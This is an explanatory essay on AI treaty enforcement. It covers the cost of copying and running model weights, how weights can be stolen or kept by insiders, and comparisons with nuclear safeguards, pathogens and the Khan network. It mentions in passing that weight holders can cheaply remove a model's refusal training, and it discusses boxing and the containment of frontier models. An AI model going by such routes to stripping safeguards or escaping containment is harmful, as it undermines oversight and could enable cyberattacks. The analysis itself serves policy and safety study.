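# The Ease of Copying Advanced AI Systems and the Enforcement of AI Treaties

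## What an AI treaty would have to enforce, and where the copying worry comes from

An AI treaty here means an agreement between states that limits who may build, hold or run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. No such treaty is in force, though researchers have drafted some. A trained AI system is a set of computer files, and anyone who can open the files can copy them. A state that wants to enforce a limit on who holds the system must therefore also deal with unauthorised copies.

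### The system and its files

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input (a question, a picture, a page of code) into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers the program multiplies by are called its weights. In training, a developer starts with more or less random weights, runs the program on enormous quantities of text and other data, and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. The result is a model, which consists of the weights and a comparatively short piece of code that runs them. The weights determine how the model behaves, even though they are "just arrays of numbers", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on publicly released models, puts it, so someone who has the weights and the code has the system.

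Running a finished model to get outputs from it is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, which means specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the calculations done on them. Training takes far more. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to be able to halt the development of superhuman AI, but the gap in scale does not depend on that view. He adds that the gap reflects how developers build AI now and that later methods might narrow it.

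Storing a model takes even less. By Barnett's figure, the weights of the top models that anyone can download come to around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, whereas making a frontier model is an industrial project. A stored copy sits on a disk and does nothing until someone loads it onto chips, when it becomes a running copy. The distinction matters a good deal for enforcement because chips draw power and cost money to run, while a disk in a drawer uses no power and costs nothing to keep.

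### What a treaty does

A treaty that restrains a technology starts with obligations, which are what each party (each state that has joined) must or must not do. Rivals seldom trust one another to meet their obligations, so arms control treaties add verification, the means by which one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. They also need a way to respond when a party breaks the rules. Enforcement, in the broad sense, covers everything the parties do to prevent, detect, stop and penalise breaches.

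MIRI's researchers published a draft agreement in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* describes each article. The United States and China would join first and other countries later. The central obligation is a ban on developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Each party would also have to stop anyone within its jurisdiction from working towards it. Another article forbids training runs above a set size.

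To allow verification, the parties would move their larger groups of AI chips into facilities that inspectors can monitor. Any party could request a challenge inspection, in which neutral inspectors examine a site at short notice. Whistleblowers would have confidential channels for reporting, and the American and Chinese intelligence services would continue their own monitoring.

A state suspected of a violation has five days to respond to an inquiry. An Executive Council, initially made up of the two founding powers, can then confirm a violation and demand extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware, or sanctions. The draft also acknowledges a right to narrow cyber or military operations against a facility developing superintelligence, after other methods have failed or in an emergency.

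Much of this comes from older agreements. The challenge inspections follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the gathering of chips into known sites follows START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic nuclear arms. But MIRI concedes that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so the draft focuses mainly on chips.

The article on withdrawal illustrates the difficulty. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, and during that year the others may take steps to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. This is sensible for chips, which inspectors can count and remove. But if the capacity were a finished model, inspectors could watch the departing state wipe every disk in its data centres and still not know whether an engineer had taken a copy home the year before.

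As of late November 2026, no binding treaty limits who may hold advanced AI, and governments are a long way from one. The accord that President Trump and a group of technology executives signed at the White House in September is voluntary, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. The United States and China agreed the same month to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but its planned content is modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, and they have agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19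 November, Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but no written statement from the talks includes this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Multilateral efforts have not got further. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states at a summit in Barbados to begin discussing a common framework for AI risk (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). A General Assembly committee passed a draft resolution on non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections (EconoTimes,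 *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). In Geneva, negotiators on autonomous weapons agreed to two more years of talks without committing to binding rules (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). None of the reported terms covers possession of a model's weights.

### Two sentences from 2018

The worry about copies predates this diplomacy. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) raised it in *Beyond MAD?*, published in a journal of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. MAD is mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither side would survive the retaliation. The article is about a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any kind of task instead of just one. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy doubted that nuclear-style deterrence would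 be enough in a world with AGI. For instance, a belligerent state could have its system work out how to wreck a rival's economy or write code that disables power grids. They also feared that competitors, which they thought could include companies and "rogue" groups as well as states, would neglect safety in their hurry.

Their preferred solution is modeled on the International Space Station. Countries would pool resources under a special UN agency to build "the world's first and only AGI", and every UN member would ratify a Benevolent AGI Treaty that makes the system a global public good.

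The plan depends on the agency controlling the only AGI, which would no longer be the case if a member state or a thief copied it. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy write that the project needs additional safeguards because an AGI would be "much easier to reproduce" than other disruptive technologies humans have developed. They call for research on how to combine collaborative development with "boxing", so that actors the treaty does not authorize cannot reproduce the system. Boxing, or confinement, means keeping an AI system inside a closed environment with controlled inputs and outputs.

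The paper gives this worry only two sentences and no analysis. It doesn't explain why reproduction would be easy, which earlier technologies it refers to, or how a copy would get out. The word "reproduce" is also ambiguous. It could mean duplicating the files or building a second system from what one has learned about the first. Either would defeat the plan, but a sealed facility is much better at preventing the theft of files than at containing knowledge that engineers carry in their heads. The lack of detail is understandable, because the paper is about a machine it places a few decades away, perhaps more, and there was no particular system to examine.

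Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's fallback has the same gap. If the world is not ready for a joint project, they propose a global watchdog with authority to track AGI programmes and freeze the unlawful ones. They recommend layering several such measures so that one makes up for the failure of another. But the watchdog looks for programmes that are developing an AGI, and somebody who has copied a finished one does not need a programme, so a single leak of the files would get past both layers.

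### The worry as an argument

The worry about copying has four premises. An unsanctioned copy here is any copy, stored or running, that is held by someone the treaty does not authorise or in a place it does not allow.

1. Copying is cheap for anyone with access.
2. Earlier treaties relied on things that are scarce, detectable and recoverable.
3. Unsanctioned copies will arise.
4. Once they exist, nobody can reliably find them or take them back.

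The conclusion is that a treaty must either prevent the first unsanctioned copy or control something other than copies.

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy compare AI with earlier technologies and worry that unsanctioned actors will get hold of the system. The rest of the argument comes from later writers, and Barnett comes closest to stating all of it. He points out that models are software, which people copy easily. Ordinary training already spreads many instances of the weights over many chips and saves versions along the way. A developer could keep a secret copy much more easily than an outsider could steal one. A state that really has deleted a dangerous model may therefore be unable to prove this to a rival, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. This problem is somewhat different from theft, because the treaty could fail even if every party were honest but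 could not prove it.

The best evidence that copies cannot be recalled comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a hosting platform can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone has posted elsewhere or kept at home. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risk after a release as irreversible. A treaty, though, would mostly have to deal with stolen or secretly held copies, which may be few and whose holders have every reason not to share them. Barnett grants that authorities might be able to stop the spread of weights that had reached only a limited group. But they could hardly confirm that nobody in the group had made another copy. Premise 4 is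 therefore about as secure as such a claim can be for published weights, but less secure for a single stolen set.

Premise 3 needs careful reading. If unsanctioned copies will arise whatever anyone does, then it is useless to tell a treaty's drafters to prevent the first one, and half of the conclusion falls away. The sensible reading is conditional: copies will arise unless somebody takes special measures against them. Some invented numbers show why this is plausible. Let *n* people have access to the weights, let each of them have a chance *p* of leaking a copy in any one year, and assume that they act independently. The chance of getting through *t* years without a leak is then

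(1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

If 1,000 people each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of leaking the system per year, the chance of no leak in ten years is about 0.37, so a leak is more likely than not even though each person is highly trustworthy. With 50 people, the chance of no leak is about 0.95. The formula treats leaks as independent, which real leaks are not, and it leaves out outside hackers. Still, it illustrates the worry that a small risk recurs over many people and many years, when a single failure may be permanent. It also gives some reason to think that prevention is not hopeless, since a treaty can limit the number of people with access.

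The conclusion rests on copies arising and then staying out of reach, so it would stand without the comparison with earlier treaties. The comparison adds a reason to doubt that drafters can reuse the methods of nuclear arms control by changing only the terms. If an older agreement turned out to have coped with something people could duplicate cheaply and hide, drafters would have a precedent to study, and the worry would look less like a new problem.

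The list leaves out the premise that one unsanctioned copy is enough to matter. Arms control can often tolerate a little cheating, since one hidden missile does not upset a balance of thousands. Whether AI is similar depends on what the model can do and how many chips the holder has to run it on. A single copy of a mediocre chatbot would not threaten a treaty. Barnett is most concerned about models that can automate AI research, because someone who holds such a model could use it to find better methods, and might need only inference to do so. One copy of such a model could therefore grow into a much larger problem for a treaty. For weaker systems the premise may be false, in which case a treaty could tolerate some leakage.

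The conclusion offers two ways out, which are to prevent the first unsanctioned copy or to control something other than copies. The surest way to prevent the first copy is not to train the model at all, as Barnett recommends. He argues that avoiding the training of dangerous models would cost far less than containing them afterwards. A treaty that does permit such a model has to keep the weights in one place, through confinement or joint control. The second option points to controlling chips, because a stored copy can't run without them. But the rules would have to reach much further than rules on training do. Barnett expects that states would need to gather up and monitor even small clusters, since one may be enough to run a copy.

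## What it takes to copy an AI system and to run the copy

Copying takes little money or effort for anyone with access, as Premise 1 states, but duplicating the files is only one of four steps required before an unsanctioned copy can do any work. A developer has to create the model, and whoever wants a copy has to gain access to the weights, duplicate them, and find machines to run the duplicate on. Duplication takes almost nothing, while the other three steps can take a lot of money or effort, and how much depends a good deal on who wants the copy.

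### Creating the model and getting at its weights

Developers rarely publish what they spend on a large model. The best-known figure concerns R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released for free download in January 2025. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), training its base model cost an estimated $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs to test parts of the design. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.788 million GPU hours for the same base model, which is about 318 years of work for a single chip.

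Newer models take more computation to train. The amount grows roughly with the number of weights, or parameters, the model uses at each step, multiplied by the amount of text it trains on. Text is measured in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters at each step and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model from 2026, DeepSeek reports 49 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That is about three times the computation, so at the same price per calculation the run would have cost around $16 million. The full cost was certainly higher, because this rough estimate leaves out staff, data, failed experiments and the additional training that follows the main run.

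The difficulty of getting access to the weights varies much more. Anyone can download an open-weight model for free. Mistral, a French developer, put the weights of its Large 4 model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. If the developer keeps the weights private, an outsider has to break in or recruit someone inside, and how hard that is depends on the security. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper that proposes a way of hiding weights in chip memory, gives two reasons why models in commercial use are exposed to theft. Serving many customers means spreading the weights over rented chips and shared data centres in different places. The files also stay the same across millions of requests, so a thief has plenty of time. The paper is promoting a defence, which is some reason to stress the danger, but both points are plausible.

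An engineer at the developer, or the developer's own government, may be able to get the model's files very easily, however good the security against foreign thieves is. An outsider who cannot reach the files may still be able to train a second model on the first one's outputs, a method called distillation.

### Duplicating the files

A simple formula gives the size of a set of weights:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

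A computer stores each of a model's weights as a series of binary digits, or bits. Developers commonly use 16, 8 or 4 bits per weight, and using fewer makes the file smaller but rounds the weights more coarsely. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights, so at 8 bits (one byte) each it takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits per second (10 Gbit/s), which is ordinary for a data centre, can move the file in 14 minutes. At 1 Gbit/s, a speed that some households can buy, the transfer takes two hours and twenty minutes. Real transfers are somewhat slower because they seldom use the whole connection.

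At 4 bits the formula gives 525 gigabytes, but the actual file is about 610 gigabytes, according to Lautier's article *Mistral Large 4* on the French site Mac4Ever. Compressed models are usually larger than the formula predicts because developers keep some weights at higher precision and store extra numbers that help undo the rounding. The formula is still close enough for planning.

The table applies it to seven large open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives the parameter counts and the scores on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure of ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Mistral Large 4's score is for the preview version, which came out three weeks before the weights.

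| Model | Parameters | Size at 8 bits | Transfer at 10 Gbit/s | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 TB | 37 minutes | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 TB | 21 minutes | 36 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 1.05 TB | 14 minutes | 38 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.0 trillion | 1.0 TB | 13 minutes | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 0.75 TB | 10 minutes | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 0.55 TB | 7 minutes | 39 |
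| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 0.32 TB | 4 minutes | 42 |

Size is a poor guide to ability here. GLM-5.3-Flash scores higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro with a fifth of the parameters, so the model that matters most to a treaty may not be the largest. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish parameter counts, but even a model ten times the size of Mistral Large 4 would take less than two and a half hours to transfer.

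Copying a terabyte takes perhaps a hundred dollars' worth of disk space and bandwidth. A training run of around $16 million costs more than 100,000 times as much. Anyone with a copy can also make more. If every holder of Mistral Large 4 passed it to one new person every 14 minutes, twenty rounds would produce over a million copies in four hours and forty minutes. No real leak would spread this regularly, since most people lack the disk space or the interest, but nothing in the files slows copying. A facility that caps outgoing data can drastically slow the first transfer, but the cap has no effect on copies already outside.

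### What one running copy needs

Running a model is harder because the chips must hold it in their own fast memory. Most large models today are "mixtures of experts", which divide much of the network into sub-networks and use only a few of them at a time. Mistral Large 4 has 128 experts. For each token it uses four, plus one that is always on, so about 52 billion parameters are active, according to news.at. This greatly reduces the calculation needed but reduces the memory needed much less, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be ready.

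The conversation takes up memory too. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written so that it need not compute them again. Engineers call this store the KV cache. It grows with the length of each conversation and with the number of conversations the model handles at once:

memory = weights + (cache per token × tokens per conversation × number of conversations)

The number of chips needed is the total divided by the memory of one chip, rounded up. Nvidia's B200, a current data-centre chip, has about 180 gigabytes. Three B200s hold 540 gigabytes, too little for the 610-gigabyte version of Mistral Large 4, while four hold 720 and leave about 110 for conversations. Lautier reports that Mistral itself requires four B200s or the newer B300s, which matches this estimate. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* gives a range of four to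 eight such chips, depending on how far the user compresses the weights. One large server holds roughly eight chips.

Larger models need more than this. By the same formula, Kimi K3 at 4 bits takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill almost all the memory of eight B200s and leave hardly any for conversations. Running it would require B300s or a second server.

The DeepSeek figures, $5.576 million for 2.788 million GPU hours, assume a rent of $2 an hour for an older Nvidia chip. At that rate, four chips would cost $8 an hour, or about $70,000 for a year of continuous use. Newer chips cost more. If a B200 rents for $5 an hour (an assumption, since prices change quickly), four would cost $480 a day, or about $175,000 a year, and an eight-chip server would cost twice that. A company or a well-funded criminal group could pay this, but most individuals could not for long.

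Someone who holds a copy of a model but has no chips faces a substantial bill and can't spread it over many customers. *CloakLM* says a competitor could serve a stolen model at "negligible marginal cost". The cost may be negligible compared with the cost of training, and for a company that already owns data centres full of chips. Mistral's documentation lists a price of $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4. A private holder paying $480 a day would have to generate almost 230 million tokens a day to match that price.

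A copy can also run on cheaper hardware. Lautier mentions 2-bit versions of Mistral Large 4 that others have compressed to between 302 and 378 gigabytes. These would fit on a desktop Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, but nobody has published measurements of how much ability they lose. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a 284-billion-parameter model on a single server with MI250 chips, which AMD introduced in 2021. Someone with a smaller model therefore doesn't necessarily need the newest hardware.

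As designs improve, running a model of a given ability also takes less computing power and memory. DeepSeek reports that when a conversation reaches a million tokens, V4-Pro needs a tenth of the cache memory that its predecessor, V3.2, needed, and about a quarter of the calculation per token. Someone who steals a newer model generally benefits from such savings, but a thief who took V3.2 would not get the ones in V4-Pro, because they come from the newer model's design.

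### Chips cap the running copies but not the stored ones

The number of copies that someone can run at once is limited by simple division:

running copies = available chips ÷ chips per copy

Each copy of Mistral Large 4 runs on four chips, so one small server can run a single copy and a thousand chips can run 250. According to Lautier, Mistral trained the model on 3,800 chips, which could run 950 copies. A 100,000-chip cluster, the upper end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model, could run 25,000. The number of copies each can run is a large part of the difference between a major developer and someone who has stolen its weights.

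One running copy of a model can handle many conversations at once if there is enough memory for their caches and the user accepts slower answers, so the number of copies shouldn't be taken for a count of workers. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* describes a single server set up for up to 64 simultaneous conversations. Total output is still capped, because all the conversations share the same chips.

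Stored copies have no comparable limit, since anyone with disk space can keep another one. Pierre Stock, a vice-president at Mistral, presents this as an advantage of open weights. He told Journal du Net that it is much harder to cut off access to a model whose weights exist all over the internet. A treaty's limit on chips can therefore stop a group from running a stored copy only while the limit is in force. A group with no chips this year can keep its copy and run it when it gets some.

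### What the files leave out

Running a model's weights requires compatible software, which is usually public for open-weight models. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a page of instructions for a widely used free program, lists the chips to use for Mistral's previous large model and gives the command that starts it. But support can lag behind a release. When Mistral published Large 3, it said it had not had time to make the model work with Transformers, another popular library.

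A stolen closed model would probably come without such help, so the thief would need to obtain the developer's code or reconstruct it. Reconstruction would be difficult because modern designs are intricate. For V4, for example, DeepSeek wrote special low-level programs and a custom system for managing the model's cache. The engineers on the MI250 project had a published model and a public technical report, but they still had to do considerable work to get correct outputs at a useful speed on chips the model was not designed for. A thief who also stole the serving code and used the same type of chip would avoid most of this work.

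A commercial AI product also includes tools around the model, such as web search, a place to run code, and programs that let the model carry out a long task step by step. Someone with a copy of the model can replace many of these tools with free software, perhaps with some loss of quality. Skilled people are harder to replace. Lu and colleagues warn that a government with a closed model of its own must maintain and improve it without help from an outside community. Someone with a stolen model also lacks that help and has to work in secret.

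During the preview of Large 4, Mistral monitored use of its service and automatically blocked malicious requests, Journal du Net reports. Nobody monitors a private copy, which benefits whoever holds it. The model has had some training to refuse harmful requests, but according to *Beyond the Binary*, anyone who holds the weights can get around this cheaply, for instance by training the model a little further on new data.

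### How fast a copy falls behind

A stolen copy of a model can fall behind within weeks, because the developer keeps improving the original. Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026, then trained the model for another three weeks before publishing the weights. In that time, according to Lautier, its score rose from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Someone who had stolen the preview weights would have had a clearly weaker model than the one anyone could download before the end of the month.

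Whole generations of models are also replaced quickly. Mistral (2025) released Large 3 on 2 December 2025 and scheduled its retirement for 31 October 2026, eleven months later. DeepSeek claims in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the base version of this model performs about as well as the base version of V4-Pro, with about a third of the parameters. The comparison uses DeepSeek's own tests, and the smaller model scored lower on one test of long documents, 45.2 against 51.5. But the Artificial Analysis scores support the general claim, with V4.1 Flash at 39 and an August version of V4 Pro at 36.

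A stolen frontier model keeps its advantage roughly until models of similar ability become free to download. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the frontier in reasoning by about three to six months. This is a developer's judgement of its own product and covers only one kind of ability, so the delay may well be longer for other tasks. If the estimate is roughly right, stealing the best closed model gives the thief an advantage over the general public for about half a year.

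That reasoning assumes that development continues, which a treaty may be trying to stop. If the parties successfully halt the training of stronger models, a stolen copy of the best model at the time of the halt would still be a copy of the best model years later. Successful limits on training would thus make old copies more valuable and increase the incentive to keep one.

A copied model falls behind newer ones, but it can still do everything it could do when it was taken. If it could find a way into a hospital's computers, it still can until the hospital fixes the weakness, however good newer models have become. The holder can also improve the copy, and Lu and colleagues note that adapting an existing model costs far less than training one from scratch. As methods improve, others may be able to rebuild the same capability for less than it first cost.

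### Whether a copy without chips matters

Because a stored copy needs chips to run, someone might argue that the worry about copying is exaggerated and that a treaty could ignore the files and concentrate on the hardware.

A copy is useless to a holder who has no chips and cannot rent any, but a single server with four to eight chips is enough to run one. Cyberattack is the clearest example of what that one copy could do, because the work consists of reading and writing code and needs no laboratory. The preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 81.7% on a test from Artificial Analysis that measures cybersecurity work from beginning to end, which Mistral calls the highest score of any model. In a comparison published by Tom's Hardware, the open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro ties for the top score on the broader index that includes this test. The ranking somewhat overstates the relative ability of open models,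 since the most capable closed models declined some of the tasks and scored close to zero on the end-to-end test, but what matters for a treaty is the work a model will do for its holder.

A model that scores well on a test may still fail to attack a defended network. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but someone who holds the weights can remove this kind of safeguard. The company acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier, as news.at reports. One server therefore seems to be enough for some serious harm, particularly where a skilled attacker directs the model. For harms that require materials and laboratory work, an attacker would need more than the server.

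One server would not be enough to compete with a state's AI programme. Repeating the training run for R1's base model on eight chips would take about forty years, and that model was already well behind the frontier by late 2026. The same limit applies to Barnett's worry about a copy that automates AI research. The copy might generate ideas continuously, but its holder would have very few chips on which to test them. Nobody can rule out methods that need much less computation, which would weaken this limit.

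The need for chips to run a copy constrains states least. A government that steals a model, or secretly keeps one it had agreed to delete, probably already has thousands of chips. It can run hundreds of copies as soon as the transfer finishes, and it has engineers to maintain them. A limit on chips would help against such a government only if it also covered the chips the government already has.

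## How copying AI compares with copying earlier dangerous technologies

Premise 2 of the argument about copying is that earlier treaties relied on things that are scarce, detectable and recoverable. This is largely true of nuclear weapons, the most common comparison for AI. It is much less true of germs and software, which governments have also tried to control. The cases are easier to compare by asking whether making the technology requires a scarce material, whether production leaves a trace that outsiders can detect, whether having one example makes the next easy to produce, and whether anyone can recover the technology or destroy it for good.

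### Nuclear weapons and the counting of material

A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium in a form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the useful variety, uranium-235, so a state has to concentrate it in a centrifuge plant. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and separating it from the spent fuel requires a chemical plant. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) calls getting this material the hardest step in making a bomb and says design and assembly are relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium also emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

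Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and accepts visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectors' main tool is material accountancy, which resembles a stocktake in a warehouse. Each plant keeps records of its nuclear material, and the inspectors check them against what they count, weigh and sample:

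unaccounted-for material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The answer should be close to zero, but it is seldom exactly zero because every measurement has some error. A large plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 0.1% could lose 8 kilograms without detecting the loss.

Eight kilograms is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Inspectors want to notice the loss of one significant quantity soon enough for other states to react. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the agency's *Safeguards Glossary*. The detection goals come from the 2001 edition, which set them for states where the IAEA had not ruled out secret nuclear activity.

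| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | One month |
| Either of these in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
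| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

A state that took plutonium metal and had everything else ready could shape it into bomb parts in ten days, but IAEA inspectors aim to detect the loss within a month. The agency's "significant quantities" are also open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake them for the minimum a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore considers the agency already chronically short of money.

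Inspectors don't need to measure everything. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, and a cheat empties four of them to get one significant quantity. If inspectors open a random share *f* of the containers, the chance that they find at least one of the *d* empty ones is approximately

1 − (1 − *f*)^*d*

Opening 44 of the 100 containers gives inspectors about a 90% chance of catching a cheat, which is the level the agency aims for with its most sensitive material. A cheat could instead take a little from every container, so inspectors also measure a smaller sample very precisely.

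Nuclear material accountancy works because matter is conserved. If plutonium is taken from a store for a secret bomb, the records no longer match the stock. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector could check every disk in the building and find exactly the files that should be there. Accountancy could in principle work for chips, but it can't detect that a copy of the weights has left the building.

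Fissile material can also be made unusable for weapons. The IAEA stops tracking it once a state has consumed it or diluted it so much that it is no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia turned 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium, enough for some 20,000 warheads, into fuel for American power stations. Deleting a copy of an AI model, by contrast, leaves any other copies usable.

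### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

Nuclear material accountancy has an excellent record at the plants that states declare. Baker finds that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under full IAEA safeguards (inspections and related checks). No state has acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although seven non-nuclear members pursued them. North Korea announced its withdrawal several years before it had a weapon. IAEA inspectors had already found, during their first inspections there, that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted.

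Until the 1990s, nuclear inspectors checked the facilities that states told them about and had very little power to look for others. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the inspections did not reveal, and Iraq came close to a bomb this way. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that gives inspectors access to a much wider range of places at short notice.

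Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger rules, but hardly anyone has tested them. The one known test was in Iran, where samples from three suspect sites contained processed uranium that the government struggled to explain. Other states had pointed the IAEA to at least some of those sites. Baker considers such tips from national intelligence services irreplaceable, because the agency has no comprehensive method for finding hidden plants.

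It takes a long time to establish that a state is hiding nothing. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA assessed 137 states that year and concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. These questions remained open after decades of inspections, even though nuclear material leaves radioactive particles on whatever it touches. A hidden copy of an AI model leaves no such particles for inspectors to detect.

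Nuclear weapons technology has also been copied. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco and took centrifuge designs home. His network later sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received plans for a warhead, and investigators found more weapon designs on the computers of Swiss engineers in the network. The Swiss government announced in 2008 that it had destroyed those files, but nobody could establish whether the network had kept others.

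Libya was far from having a bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003. It had weapon designs and crates of centrifuge parts, but no significant amount of enriched uranium. The designs could no longer be contained, but this mattered less than one might expect because a buyer still had to produce the fissile material. A set of AI model weights, by contrast, is a finished product that needs only machines to run it. The chips in those machines can also be reused to run other copies, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium.

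### Pathogens that grow from a vial

Pathogens are the closest physical counterpart to a file because bacteria and viruses copy themselves, so someone who obtains one vial of a dangerous strain has little need for another. A bacterium that divides every half hour has more than a billion descendants after fifteen hours if it has enough to feed on. Growing it takes much the same equipment as a vaccine factory uses.

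The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans states from developing or stockpiling germ weapons. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that the convention has no international agency to inspect its members. The Soviet Union helped to found the convention but broke it from the start. It set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which employed tens of thousands of people and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

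Western governments had reason to be suspicious. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. An accident and a defector did most to expose a programme that had the workforce of a large industry and had run for almost two decades under a treaty that banned it.

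The convention had no inspections, so this does not show that inspections would have failed. Iraq is a better test. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors could go almost anywhere in the country, and it still took them four years to get the government to admit that it had made biological weapons. Their best lead came from purchase records, which showed that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, the food for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. The medium was a bulky input that the programme needed, and it was much easier to find than a vial of bacteria.

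States tried to give the Biological Weapons Convention a verification system in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. The convention still has no verification system.

Smallpox shows both what cooperation alone can achieve and where it falls short. After the disease disappeared in nature, the World Health Organization persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over, and since the 1980s only two sites, one American and one Russian, have officially held the virus. In 2014, however, staff clearing a storage room on a US government research campus in Maryland found vials of smallpox from the 1950s. The people responsible had forgotten about them, not hidden them, and a hard drive containing a copy of an AI system could be forgotten in the same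 way.

Destroying every vial of smallpox may no longer be enough to eliminate the virus. In 2017 news emerged that David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox that nobody had seen in nature for decades. They worked from a published genome, ordered the DNA in pieces from a commercial supplier and assembled it, for about $100,000. The genome is about 212,000 letters long and would fit in 53 kilobytes at two bits a letter, about a twenty-millionth of the size of Mistral Large 4. A virus can therefore be stored as data in almost the same sense as a model. It takes a skilled laboratory to turn that data into a virus, just as it takes chips to run a model's weights.

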